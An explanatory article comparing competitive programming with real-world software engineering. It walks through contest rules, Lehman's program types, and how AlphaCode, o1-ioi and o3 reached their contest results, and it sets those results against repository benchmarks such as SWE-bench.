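# Competitive programming as a closed part of software engineering

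## What a programming contest asks and what software engineering asks

Competitive programming is a mind sport in which people write short programs in a limited time. Organisers state an algorithmic problem in full, and contestants submit source code. A judging system runs the code on hidden test data and accepts or rejects it. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) traces its history to 1970 and now draws university students from about a hundred countries. Secondary-school pupils compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and the website Codeforces holds open rounds throughout the year.

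Software engineering covers far more than a programming contest does. Engineers decide what a program should do, build it, and then change it for years while other people depend on it. They make most of these changes in a repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history, where they fix reported bugs and add features while trying to keep everything else working.

AI systems have overtaken human contestants in programming contests, but are less reliable when working in repositories. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of IOI 2026, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best human contestant scored 498.27. The system's run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing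 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that had passed automated tests. Even allowing for inconsistency in their own reviews, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

The two results are hard to compare because the IOI system is a contest specialist and the newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. General models, which are trained for many kinds of task, are strong at contests too. When Ficek and colleagues gave models a single attempt at the IOI 2025 problems, GLM 5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, earned 66.0% of the points, against 50.7% for their own larger specialist. Scores on repository tasks are also rising fast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months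 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real repositories. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, which makes both percentages hard to interpret.

### How a contest runs

This small problem is invented but typical of programming contests. The input is a number n, between 2 and 200,000, followed by n whole numbers, each between minus two billion and plus two billion. The program must print the smallest difference between any two of those n numbers, using at most two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

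The obvious program compares every number with every other. That takes about n² steps, and 200,000 squared is 40 billion. A fast compiled program runs between a hundred million and a billion simple steps a second, so this one would need at least 40 seconds. Comparing each pair only once would halve the time, but the program would still be too slow. A better program first sorts the numbers. The two closest values are then adjacent, because any value between them would be closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours in one pass. Sorting takes about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times n must be halved to reach 1. For 200,000 that is about 17.6, so sorting takes about 3.5 million steps, or a few hundredths of a second at most. Experienced contestants use the limit on n to work out what kind of method they need. A limit of 200,000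 rules out n² steps and suggests that a method near n log n exists.

The organisers check a program with hidden tests, which are inputs the contestant never sees during the contest. For this problem they would include a list of the full 200,000 numbers, to catch slow programs, and a list with a repeated value, for which the answer is zero. They would probably also include a list containing only minus two billion and plus two billion. The difference is four billion, which is too large for a standard 32-bit signed integer, so a program that stores it in one would print a wrong answer. The contestant receives only a verdict. At the ICPC, a rejected program gets one of four: compilation error, run-time error, time-limit exceeded or wrong answer.

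Scoring rules vary between contests. In the ICPC World Finals, three students share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts as solved only if their program passes every hidden test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, then by total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected attempt at that problem. For example, a team that solves a problem in minute 90 after two rejections adds 130 minutes. Rejected attempts at a problem the team never solves add no time.

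IOI contestants work alone on three tasks a day for two days, with 100 points for each task. The organisers divide each task into subtasks with different limits. A subtask of the smallest-difference problem might cap n at 2,000, so the n² program would need only four million steps and would earn the subtask's points. Under IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025), a program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in it, and the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across up to 50 submissions. Someone whose first program gets 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second gets 0 and 40, ends with 70. This scoring rewards partial solutions and repeated attempts, which matters a great deal for machines.

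Codeforces rewards speed. Its founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, set out the default rules more than a decade ago, though organisers can vary them for a particular round. A problem loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute and 50 points for each earlier attempt that counts, but its value never falls below 30% of the starting value. A contestant who solves a 1,000-point problem after 50 minutes and one failed attempt earns 750 points. During the round, the judging system runs only a small set of "pretests", and the full set decides the result afterwards. Before the full set runs, contestants who give up the right to resubmit a problem can read rivals' programs for it and propose an input that breaks them. Each successful "hack" earns 100 points, and each failed one loses 50.

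Codeforces also keeps a rating for each contestant from one round to the next. It is a version of the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. In a contest with thousands of entrants, E serves as the chance that A finishes above B. A's expected place is one plus the sum of the chances that each other entrant finishes above A, and A's rating rises after a better finish than that. The rating shows only how a person or program does against others on contest problems, and its points can't be converted into a measure of any other work.

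### What an issue leaves unsaid

An issue is a written report of a fault, or a request for a feature, that someone posts to a project. Suppose a user of a calendar program writes: "After I flew to Lisbon my exported events were an hour off. Export should keep the time I typed." This example is invented too, but anyone who has maintained software will recognise it. The user has left out:

- which version of the program, and which of its export formats;
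- whether "the time I typed" means the reading on the clock or the moment in time (a daily seven o'clock alarm should keep its clock reading, while a call with someone in another city should keep its moment);
- what should happen to a weekly event when the clocks change;
- whether files that people exported last year must still load correctly;
- whether other programs already rely on the present behaviour, fault and all;
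- how this project likes its code written and tested.

A developer can settle some of this by reading the code but has to ask people about the rest. The fix mostly affects people who took no part in the conversation. Users miss appointments if the fix is wrong. Another company's program had been subtracting the extra hour, so its times are an hour early once the bug is fixed. The maintainers look after the new code for years, often long after its author has moved on.

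Real issues have the same gaps, and researchers' attempts to fill them give decent evidence of how large they are. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) turns the histories of 41 repositories into self-contained tasks for AI models. The researchers found that commit messages, the notes developers attach to their changes, were often incomplete or missing. They also note that solving an issue typically takes a long exchange among users, contributors and maintainers, with screenshots and links. So they had people rewrite each problem statement and add a list of requirements, down to details such as the route names a web interface should use. Where necessary, they also supplied the names of the classes and functions that the tests would use. They say the resulting scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed request once the ambiguity has been removed.

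OpenAI still found broken tasks when it audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged, and the reviewers marked 249 as broken. Some tests required implementation details that were not in the request, so correct programs failed. Other tests checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. According to OpenAI, these problems arose because developers wrote the issues for each other in the middle of a discussion, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. A contest organiser, by contrast, writes the statement and tests together so that strangers can solve the problem without asking questions.

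### Five properties of a closed domain

In a closed domain, every task's goal, inputs, allowed actions and test of success are fixed in advance and stated in full. We can break this definition into five properties and compare programming contests and software engineering on each.

| Property | Smallest-difference problem | Calendar issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete statement | One page contains everything a correct program needs | Much of the request lies in the code, in old discussions and in people's heads |
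| Fixed goal | The same for every contestant until the end | Maintainers may decide during review that they want a new setting instead |
| Cheap and decisive checking | A machine gives a final verdict in seconds | Tests cover part of it; people judge the rest and disagree |
| No lasting side effects | A rejected program costs minutes or points | A bad release damages data, and later code builds on it |
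| A world that does not change in response | The tests stay the same whatever anyone submits | Users and other programs adapt to the new export |

Contests largely satisfy these properties, but problem statements do contain mistakes, and contestants may ask about them. The IOI committee generally answers yes or no only when it judges the statement wrong, ambiguous or confusing. Otherwise it refers the contestant back to the text. A question that deserves an answer is therefore a sign of a defect at the IOI, while in a software repository it is a normal part of the work.

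A contest's verdict is decisive because everyone has agreed to accept it, but it can be wrong. The hidden tests are only a sample of the possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass them, which is why Codeforces rewards people for finding inputs that break each other's solutions. The IOI rules forbid contestants to reconstruct the test data from feedback and fit a program to it.

The fifth property also needs some care, because ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024) allow interactive problems, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with a judge program whose replies can depend on what it receives. But those replies follow rules that the organisers set beforehand, and nobody changes their habits because of the contestant's program.

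Checking is less consistent in software repositories than in programming contests, where the judges have to accept the official solutions. METR gave its reviewers human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without identifying them as such, and the reviewers accepted only about 68%. They rated around 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

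### Lehman's three types of program

The computer scientist Meir Lehman proposed a similar classification in his 1980 paper "Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution". He sorted programs into three types, S, P and E, by how they relate to the world outside them.

An S-program has a specification that completely defines its function, so the specification alone determines whether the program is correct. Lehman's examples include finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and solving the eight queens puzzle (placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another), according to Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a summary that quotes heavily from the paper. Solutions to the smallest-difference problem and to nearly every ICPC and IOI problem are also S-programs.

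A chess-playing program is Lehman's example of a P-program. The rules of chess are exact, and in principle so is the best move, which a program could find by listing every game that could follow from the position and working back from the endings, assuming that each side always chooses what is best for it. There are far too many possible games to list, so a real chess program has to approximate, and people judge it by how well it plays. Heuristic contests fit the same description. The organisers set a problem for which nobody can compute the best answer in the time allowed, such as planning delivery routes for hundreds of vans, and rank programs by the quality of the answers they find.

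Lehman's P type covers more than chess, though, and accounts differ on how precise its problem statements are. In the summary that gives the chess example, P-programs start from a problem that can be stated precisely. The Morning Paper's *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) quotes Lehman as writing that the problem statement can "in general, no longer be precise", since it models a messy real situation. Chess and heuristic contests have precisely stated problems. They have all five properties of a closed domain, if an opponent who replies within the rules counts as part of the game. They differ from the eight queens problem only in that a perfect answer is out of reach.

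E-programs carry out some human or social activity and become part of the world they model. Examples include operating systems, stock-trading software and the calendar. In *Software Evolution*, Lehman and Ramil (2003) describe a feedback process in which building, installing and using a system changes both the application and the domain in which it operates. Code can therefore stop suiting its users even if nobody changes it. The division into program types does not depend on Lehman's "laws" of software growth, which he derived from data on large systems and which critics have disputed.

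Lehman also held that developers can keep dividing a P- or E-program into parts until every part is an S-program with its own specification. If so, a strong contest programmer, human or machine, would be useful in many parts of a large system. Somebody still has to choose the division and write the specifications, and Lehman regarded the parts as complete and correct only for the time being. His classification can't settle how much of software engineering is choosing and specifying the parts, and how much is implementing them.

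### Why closed domains suit machine learning

A model can learn from millions of attempts at a task if each attempt can be checked decisively and with little compute. Ficek and colleagues built two models, and the smaller one illustrates the main methods one after another. They started from a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and collected 22,000 past contest problems, none of them from IOI 2025. Before further training, the starting model averaged 130 out of 600 points on the IOI 2025 problems with single attempts.

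Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example solutions. The examples here were 1.2 million solutions from a stronger model, with their reasoning. The average rose to 280.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. A program earned 1 for full credit on the tests and 0 for anything less. Training then compared the 16 programs for each problem with their average score. If four pass, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces those four and discourages the twelve that failed. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL raised the model's average score only to 291. The researchers hypothesize that the gain was small because fine-tuning had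 already given the model a strong starting point, and because a single pass or fail gives very little information about an attempt that can run to 255,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes.

Test-time compute is computation spent while solving a problem, through longer reasoning or many attempts. The researchers had the model write up to 200 programs for a task, submitted ten that differed from one another, and fed the subtask scores back to the model. They did this for five rounds, which used all 50 submissions that the IOI allows. The average score rose from 291 to 468, past the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

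The first round, when the model had no scores yet, already brought the average to about 361. The four rounds with feedback added another 108 points. The form of the feedback seems to matter. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the only feedback is accepted or rejected, the same procedure raised the number of problems solved from 8.6 to 9.4 out of 12 and then stalled. The researchers suspect that a bare verdict gives the model too little information.

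This also affects how the contest record compares with METR's result. The IOI rules allow 50 scored attempts at every task, while the patches in METR's study were single attempts. The models could not answer a reviewer's objection as a human contributor would, so METR does not claim that its result reveals a fundamental limit on them. A fairer trial would let a model respond to review, but maintainers cannot review 50 versions of every patch, and their limited capacity for review is one of the differences between a contest and a codebase.

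Chess and Go programs came to beat every human player, but their skill did not transfer to strategy outside those games. Does training on contest problems likewise improve a model only at contests, or does it also make the model better at working in software repositories?

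## AlphaCode: contest problems solved by sampling and filtering

AlphaCode was the first AI system to do about as well as an ordinary contestant on Codeforces. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced it in February 2022, and *Science* published the research that December. AlphaCode 2 followed a year later. For each problem, both systems wrote up to a million programs, discarded most of them with quick automatic checks, and submitted at most ten. The systems of 2025 and 2026 are far stronger, but AlphaCode's method is simple enough that we can examine each part and see which would still work outside a contest.

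### From public code to ten submissions

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained their models in two stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learned to predict code by training on 715 gigabytes of public files from GitHub, a website that hosts software repositories. This made it fluent in code, but a pretrained model with a billion parameters solved none of the contest problems held back for evaluation, even with 13,000 attempts at each.

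The researchers then fine-tuned their models, the largest of which had 41 billion parameters, on 13,328 past contest problems and the programs people had submitted for them. A label marked each program as correct or incorrect, so the models could learn from failures too. When the researchers later generated new programs, they always set the label to "correct". All the training data was older than the evaluation problems, so the models couldn't have seen published solutions to them.

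Pretraining still mattered a great deal. A billion-parameter model trained only on contest problems solved 10.5% of the validation problems (117 Codeforces problems set aside for development), against 21.5% for one pretrained on GitHub code first. This is transfer from repository code to contests, and we are mainly interested in the reverse. But pretraining on a dataset of mostly ordinary prose, with some GitHub code, gave 21.2%, so the benefit may have little to do with repositories as such.

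For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, or samples, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the samples, the researchers put random difficulty ratings and topic tags such as "number theory" into the prompts. The system ran every sample on the example tests, the one or two inputs and outputs printed in the problem statement, and discarded the more than 99% that failed. On roughly one problem in ten, no sample passed.

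Thousands of programs could still remain, many of which did the same thing with different code. So the researchers trained a second model to write test inputs, and used 50 per problem. The method didn't need the correct outputs for these inputs, which nobody knew. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on the inputs and grouped those with identical outputs into clusters. It then submitted one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect programs can fail in many ways.

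### The arithmetic of a million samples

Suppose one sample in 100,000 is correct. A batch of 1,000 samples then has about a 1% chance of containing a correct one, and a batch of 100,000 has about a 63% chance. A million samples contain ten correct ones on average, with about a one in 22,000 chance of containing none.

Correct programs are rarer for some problems than for others, so each increase in sampling lets the model solve some more problems. Without clustering, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added between 3.6 and 7 percentage points, and Li and colleagues note that the computation required soon becomes prohibitive.

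A correct program among a million samples is useful only if the system can find it. Suppose ten of the million are correct and 1% of the wrong ones pass the example tests, which is close to the pass rate of AlphaCode's samples. About 10,000 wrong programs then survive alongside the ten correct ones. If the system submitted ten survivors at random, it would solve only about 1% of such problems, though that is about a hundred times more than it would solve by picking ten from the full million.

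This is why AlphaCode needed clustering. If the ten right programs agree on all 50 inputs, they form a cluster of ten, whose rank depends on how the wrong programs are grouped. If the wrong programs fall into 5,000 clusters of two, the right cluster is the largest and AlphaCode submits from it first. If they fall into 50 clusters of 200, the right cluster ranks 51st and AlphaCode never submits from it. This is plausible whenever many samples share a mistake, such as overlooking the same awkward input. In practice, clustering helped modestly, raising the largest model's result from 31.8% to 34.2%. Perfect selection from the same samples would have solved many more problems.

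### Results on Codeforces

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 entrants. They simulated running it live on 7,500 of Google's AI chips, with submissions at three points during each contest. After the contests had ended, they sent the programs to the real Codeforces judging system and worked out where AlphaCode would have placed, counting penalties for time and rejected attempts. They ran the evaluation three times, reusing the same samples in a different order.

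On average, 54.3% of entrants did better than AlphaCode. The figure ranged from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. AlphaCode's estimated Codeforces rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The rating looks better than the placings, probably because stronger contestants enter more often. AlphaCode mostly solved easy problems. The hardest one it solved within ten submissions had a difficulty rating of 1700, on a scale that runs to 3500.

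AlphaCode's average placing would have been 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and 77.2% with the largest, so the number of chips matters, because more chips would find solutions sooner. The researchers also gave AlphaCode a slight advantage on problems that accept several different answers by changing the example outputs to the ones that most human solutions produced, which no contestant could have known during the contest. This affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.

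AlphaCode needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. When the researchers lifted the limit of ten submissions per problem, the average placing improved to 48.8%, but submissions per solved problem rose to an average of 28.8. In one of those runs, AlphaCode solved one of the easiest problems after 345 rejected submissions.

Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical because contestants have to invent an algorithm as well as implement it. In DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), he said AlphaCode performed at the level of "a promising new competitor". DeepMind said the result was far from winning competitions. Yujia Li, the project's leader, told GeekWire that AlphaCode solved around 30% of problems in ten submissions, while top programmers solved more than 90% in one.

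AlphaCode 2 kept AlphaCode's design but replaced its models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the team fine-tuned several versions of Gemini Pro, a general model, and again drew up to a million samples per problem. The example tests now removed only about 95% of them, leaving around 50,000. The system kept the ten largest clusters, and a second fine-tuned Gemini model estimated which program in each was most likely to be correct.

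On 77 problems from 12 contests with more than 8,000 entrants each, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. The team estimated that AlphaCode 2 would have beaten 85% of entrants on average. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match the original's results with a million. A better model also makes selection easier. If the share of correct programs rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a million samples contain 1,000 correct programs instead of ten, and their cluster is much more likely to be among the ten largest.

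The team still listed weaknesses: the system needed a lot of trial and error, cost too much to use at scale, and depended on filtering. When people specified extra properties for the filter to check, their combined result with the system rose above the 90th percentile.

### What the method would need in a codebase

In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that AlphaCode depended completely on the supplied examples. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them, whereas human contestants could usually manage with a little more work. His estimate matches the arithmetic above for hard problems, where correct programs are so rare that one would want a million samples, but it is too high for easier ones. If one sample in 100 is correct, ten random picks include a correct program about 10% of the time without any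 filter, so filtering can improve the odds at most tenfold.

A codebase rarely comes with such examples. The calendar program with the export fault will have tests, but they check what the program already does, and a patch that changes nothing would pass them all. To filter patches, somebody has to write a test that fails now and would pass after a correct fix, and to do that they must first settle what the user meant by "the time I typed". A model could write the test instead, but if it guessed the user's meaning wrong, the filter would throw away the right patches and keep the wrong ones.

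AlphaCode's models did badly when a problem statement left out essential information. Li and colleagues gave a billion-parameter model a simplified problem about the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of its samples were correct. When they replaced "product" with "function", without specifying the function, the share fell to 0.03%. A person could hardly do better from that statement alone, but would ask which function was meant.

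Running the candidates is also harder outside contests. A contest program reads text, prints text and stops within seconds, so a million of them can run with little risk. Checking them can still be slow, and *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one evaluation can easily take more than a minute. If a project's tests took ten minutes, testing a million patches one at a time would take 19 years. Faulty export code might also overwrite files or send wrong appointments to other people's calendars. Each trial would need an isolated copy of the program, realistic data, and stand-ins for the outside services it uses.

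Clustering works because contest outputs are easy to compare. Two correct patches to a calendar program, by contrast, might write the same event with its fields in a different order or name the time zone differently. A strict comparison would put them in separate clusters, so someone would have to define which differences matter. Contests have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems accepted more than one answer.

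AlphaCode 2 left 44 of its 77 problems unsolved. At ten submissions each, that could mean 440 rejected programs alongside 33 accepted ones. A judging system can easily handle this many, but if they were patches to a software project, maintainers would have to read every one.

Automatic tests could stand in for the maintainers, but a large search is very good at finding wrong programs that pass them. Li and colleagues took 50 problems for which a model's programs had passed the tests collected from Codeforces and other sources, checked one passing program for each by hand, and found that 62% were wrong. They then generated more tests by altering existing inputs, kept only those on which 30 correct human solutions agreed, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. This cut the share of wrong programs to 4%, although 46% were still wrong or too slow. The method relied on those 30 correct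 solutions, and a project adding a new feature has no correct solution to compare against.

Program length may also limit this method. Davis reasoned that if a 20-line program needs a million samples, a 200-line program might need 10^60, because all ten 20-line parts would have to be right in the same sample. This follows only if the parts can't be checked separately. If each part had its own examples, the ten parts would need ten million samples in total, but the program would have to be divided into fully specified parts, as Lehman had in mind.

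Li and colleagues saw "few direct applications of this work outside of competitive programming", and expected uses such as longer code completions or faster versions of existing code to need further work. Their final models also did significantly worse than plainer ones on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They attributed this to the architecture, which they had chosen for tasks that split into a problem and a solution, so the result isn't good evidence that contest training damages other skills. In *Understanding the limits of AI coding*, a letter to *Science*, Hendler (2023) pointed to work that the contest results did not cover, such as maintaining code, keeping it readable for other programmers and testing it for safety.

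OpenAI reused sampling and clustering in o1-ioi, its entry for the 2024 IOI. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also covers HackerRank Astra, a benchmark of 65 multi-file project tasks. Astra supplies no public tests, so OpenAI could not use its hand-built selection methods there, and any improvement had to come from the models.

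## OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3: a contest specialist overtaken by a general model

OpenAI built o1-ioi to enter the 2024 IOI, and within months its more general model o3 had outscored it on the same six problems. OpenAI's paper on the two systems compares them as rival approaches. o1-ioi had extra training on programming and a selection procedure that people designed around the IOI's rules, while o3 had far more training and developed more of its methods itself. The paper also reports how OpenAI's models did on software engineering tasks as their contest results improved.

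Both systems followed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used RL to make o1 better at breaking problems down, noticing its mistakes and trying another approach. o1 could also write and run code as it worked. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, had an estimated Codeforces rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors. o1-preview, an early version of o1, reached 1258 (62nd percentile), and o1 reached 1673 (89th).

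Long reasoning helps for much the same reason as checking a program's parts separately. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, only one sample in 1,024 will have all ten right, but a model that can recognise a wrong step and redo it needs only about 20 attempts at individual steps. In September 2024 a commenter made the first half of this argument in sberens's Codeforces thread about the new models. The commenter thought that generating 1,000 solutions and narrowing them to ten would fail on harder problems, so this type of AI would not become a grandmaster (a rating of at least 2400).

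### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with a focus on hard programming problems, C++ and the IOI's submission format. This raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807.

The rest of the system was a more elaborate version of AlphaCode's sampling and clustering. To suit the IOI's scoring, OpenAI split every problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate statement for each. The model then wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.

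o1-ioi also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and others, called validators, to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system accepted an input if at least 75% of the validators passed it, and clustered the candidate solutions by their outputs on 256 such inputs per subtask.

AlphaCode had started with the largest clusters, but o1-ioi ranked clusters by score. It scored each program with a learned function, deducting points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was its programs' average score, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it, so after a failure the system was more likely to try a different idea. OpenAI chose the weights by simulating the whole process on problems from earlier IOIs.

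The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and dropping each one once it had full marks. It could also use a solved subtask to rule out wrong programs for larger ones. In the smallest-difference problem, for instance, one subtask might allow lists of up to 2,000 numbers and another up to 200,000. Once a program has full marks on the first, its answers for short lists are almost certainly right, so the system could discard, without using a submission, any program for the second subtask that gave different answers on those lists.

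With the IOI committee's permission, OpenAI entered o1-ioi under the same conditions as human contestants, with ten hours for the six problems. It scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs per problem at random, without the selection procedure, would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure gained only 57 of the roughly 206 points between the random picks and the 10,000 submissions.

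Selection helped more on Codeforces, where OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214 (98th percentile), 541 points above o1. The extra training added 134 of those points and selection added 407. About three quarters of the specialist's advantage over o1 therefore came from a procedure that relied heavily on public tests, which most repository tasks don't have.

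### How o3 checked its own work

OpenAI gave o3 more RL and left the strategy largely to the model. o3 attempted the IOI 2024 problems after the event. It received the complete statement of each problem and wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, which was the submission limit. OpenAI did not cluster the programs or divide the problems into subtasks. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold. People still chose the rule for picking programs, but nothing in the rule is specific to the IOI. The paper does not explain why the rule works, though longer attempts may contain more checking.

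Part of that checking was what human contestants call stress testing. When o3 had written a fast program whose correctness was hard to establish, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared their outputs. For the smallest-difference problem, the slow program would compare every number with every other, which is easy to get right and runs instantly on a list of five. Running both programs on thousands of short random lists would soon expose most mistakes in the fast one.

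In the paper's example, o3 ran two programs on strings of up to four letters, made at most 30 comparisons and found no mismatch. OpenAI says such strategies emerged from RL without anyone designing them. Contestants have long explained the idea to each other online, so it was probably in o3's pretraining data. In that case, RL would have taught the model when to use it.

This check can miss errors. If o3 misread the problem, both programs could share the misunderstanding and agree on wrong answers. Tests on short lists of small numbers would also miss the overflow fault described earlier.

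The method can work in a repository when the existing code is correct. A developer who rewrites a function to make it faster can use the old version as the slow program. In the calendar example, though, the old version has the fault, so there is nothing correct to compare against.

### What the 2724 rating measured

An early version of o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, in the 99.8th percentile, and passed the grandmaster threshold that o1-ioi had missed. By the Elo formula, its 510-point lead over o1-ioi gives it about a 95% chance of finishing ahead in any one contest. The commenter's doubts about sampling and filtering were correct for o1-ioi but did not apply to models that reason for longer.

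o3 still benefited from sampling, however. An appendix to the paper says that o3 used a learned scoring function to rank its programs, and the results for each problem show it choosing ten submissions from 1,162 samples. Added up over the twelve test contests, those results imply that a single sample would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems and ten random samples about 62. The ten top-ranked samples solved 73. On one problem with a difficulty rating of 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the very first submission was one of them. The ranking was learned, so OpenAI can fairly say that it replaced the hand-built pipeline, but 2724 is not the rating of a model that answers once.

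Speed was another possible source of inflation. After OpenAI first announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024, raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, pointed out that Codeforces rewards fast solutions. A model that solved problems within a minute each could reach that rating in the hardest division with a good chance of solving problems rated 2100 to 2400. The scoring in OpenAI's paper deals with most of this objection. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. o3 also solved 11 problems rated 2700 or higher, including one rated 3400. The best human contestants were still ahead, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, against roughly 70% for o3.

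The scores make the comparison between the specialist and the general model look cleaner than it is. OpenAI (2025) said when it released o3 in April 2025 that it had increased both training compute and test-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. It has not reported what o3 would have scored with o1-ioi's selection procedure, or what o1-ioi would have scored with ten times the training compute. Hand-built procedures can still greatly improve a weaker model's results, as one did for Ficek and colleagues' smaller specialist model.

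A general model may still have trained on contest problems. OpenAI tracked its models' progress during training with a validation set made up mostly of easier Codeforces problems, and the paper does not say how much of o3's RL used contest problems. The result is good evidence that more training and longer reasoning can replace a selection procedure designed by people. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model can become this good at contests without practising on contest problems.

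### Software engineering scores beside the ratings

The paper used two tests of software work. HackerRank Astra, which Xing, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) introduced, tests whether a model can build features with web frameworks such as React and Django. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from real repositories, which human reviewers screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. A model resolves an issue if its patch makes the project's tests pass.

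| System | Codeforces rating | Astra, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 50.9% | 33.2% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 60.9% | 41.3% |
| o1 | 1673 | 63.9% | 48.9% |
| o1-ioi, with selection | 2214 | not reported | not reported |
| o3, early versions | 2724 | not reported | 71.7% |

Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. The paper's text gives o1's Astra score and the gains between models, so the other two scores were calculated by subtraction.

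The SWE-bench column comes from announcements because the paper's text gives only gains. The GPT-4o score is from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the o1-preview and o1 scores are from OpenAI's release of o1 to developers (OpenAI, 2024), and the o3 score is from InfoQ's *OpenAI Announces ‘o3’ Reasoning Model*. The paper reports gains of 8.1, 8.6 and 22.8 percentage points, which would put o3 at 72.7%, one point above the announced score. The first and last gains match the announcements, but the announced scores give 7.6 for the middle one. The paper's 8.6 therefore looks like a slip, although the announced o1 score is for a newer version of the model and the paper may have used another.

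OpenAI concluded that better reasoning carries over from contests to "real-world tasks like software engineering". The table seems to support this well. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by about 1.8 points for every 100 points of Codeforces rating in each of the first two steps between models, and by about 2.2 from o1 to o3. A straight line fitted to the first three models would have predicted o3's score to within about four points.

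A smaller model from the same family, o3-mini, does not fit the pattern. OpenAI (2025) reported that at its highest reasoning setting it had a Codeforces rating of 2073, 400 points above o1's. On the earlier pattern, it should have scored seven or eight points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, but both scored about 49%. The rating lead may have been smaller, since Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI* gives a later figure of 1891 for o1, but o3-mini's rating is still higher.

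### What else changed between the models

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, can change these scores almost as much as a new model does. o3-mini solved 39% of the SWE-bench tasks with Agentless, an open-source harness that leads a model through fixed steps, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. That 22-point difference is almost as large as the gain from o1 to o3. OpenAI used Agentless for o1-preview because that model had no training in running code or editing files. o3 was trained with RL to use tools, but the paper does not name the harness behind its score.

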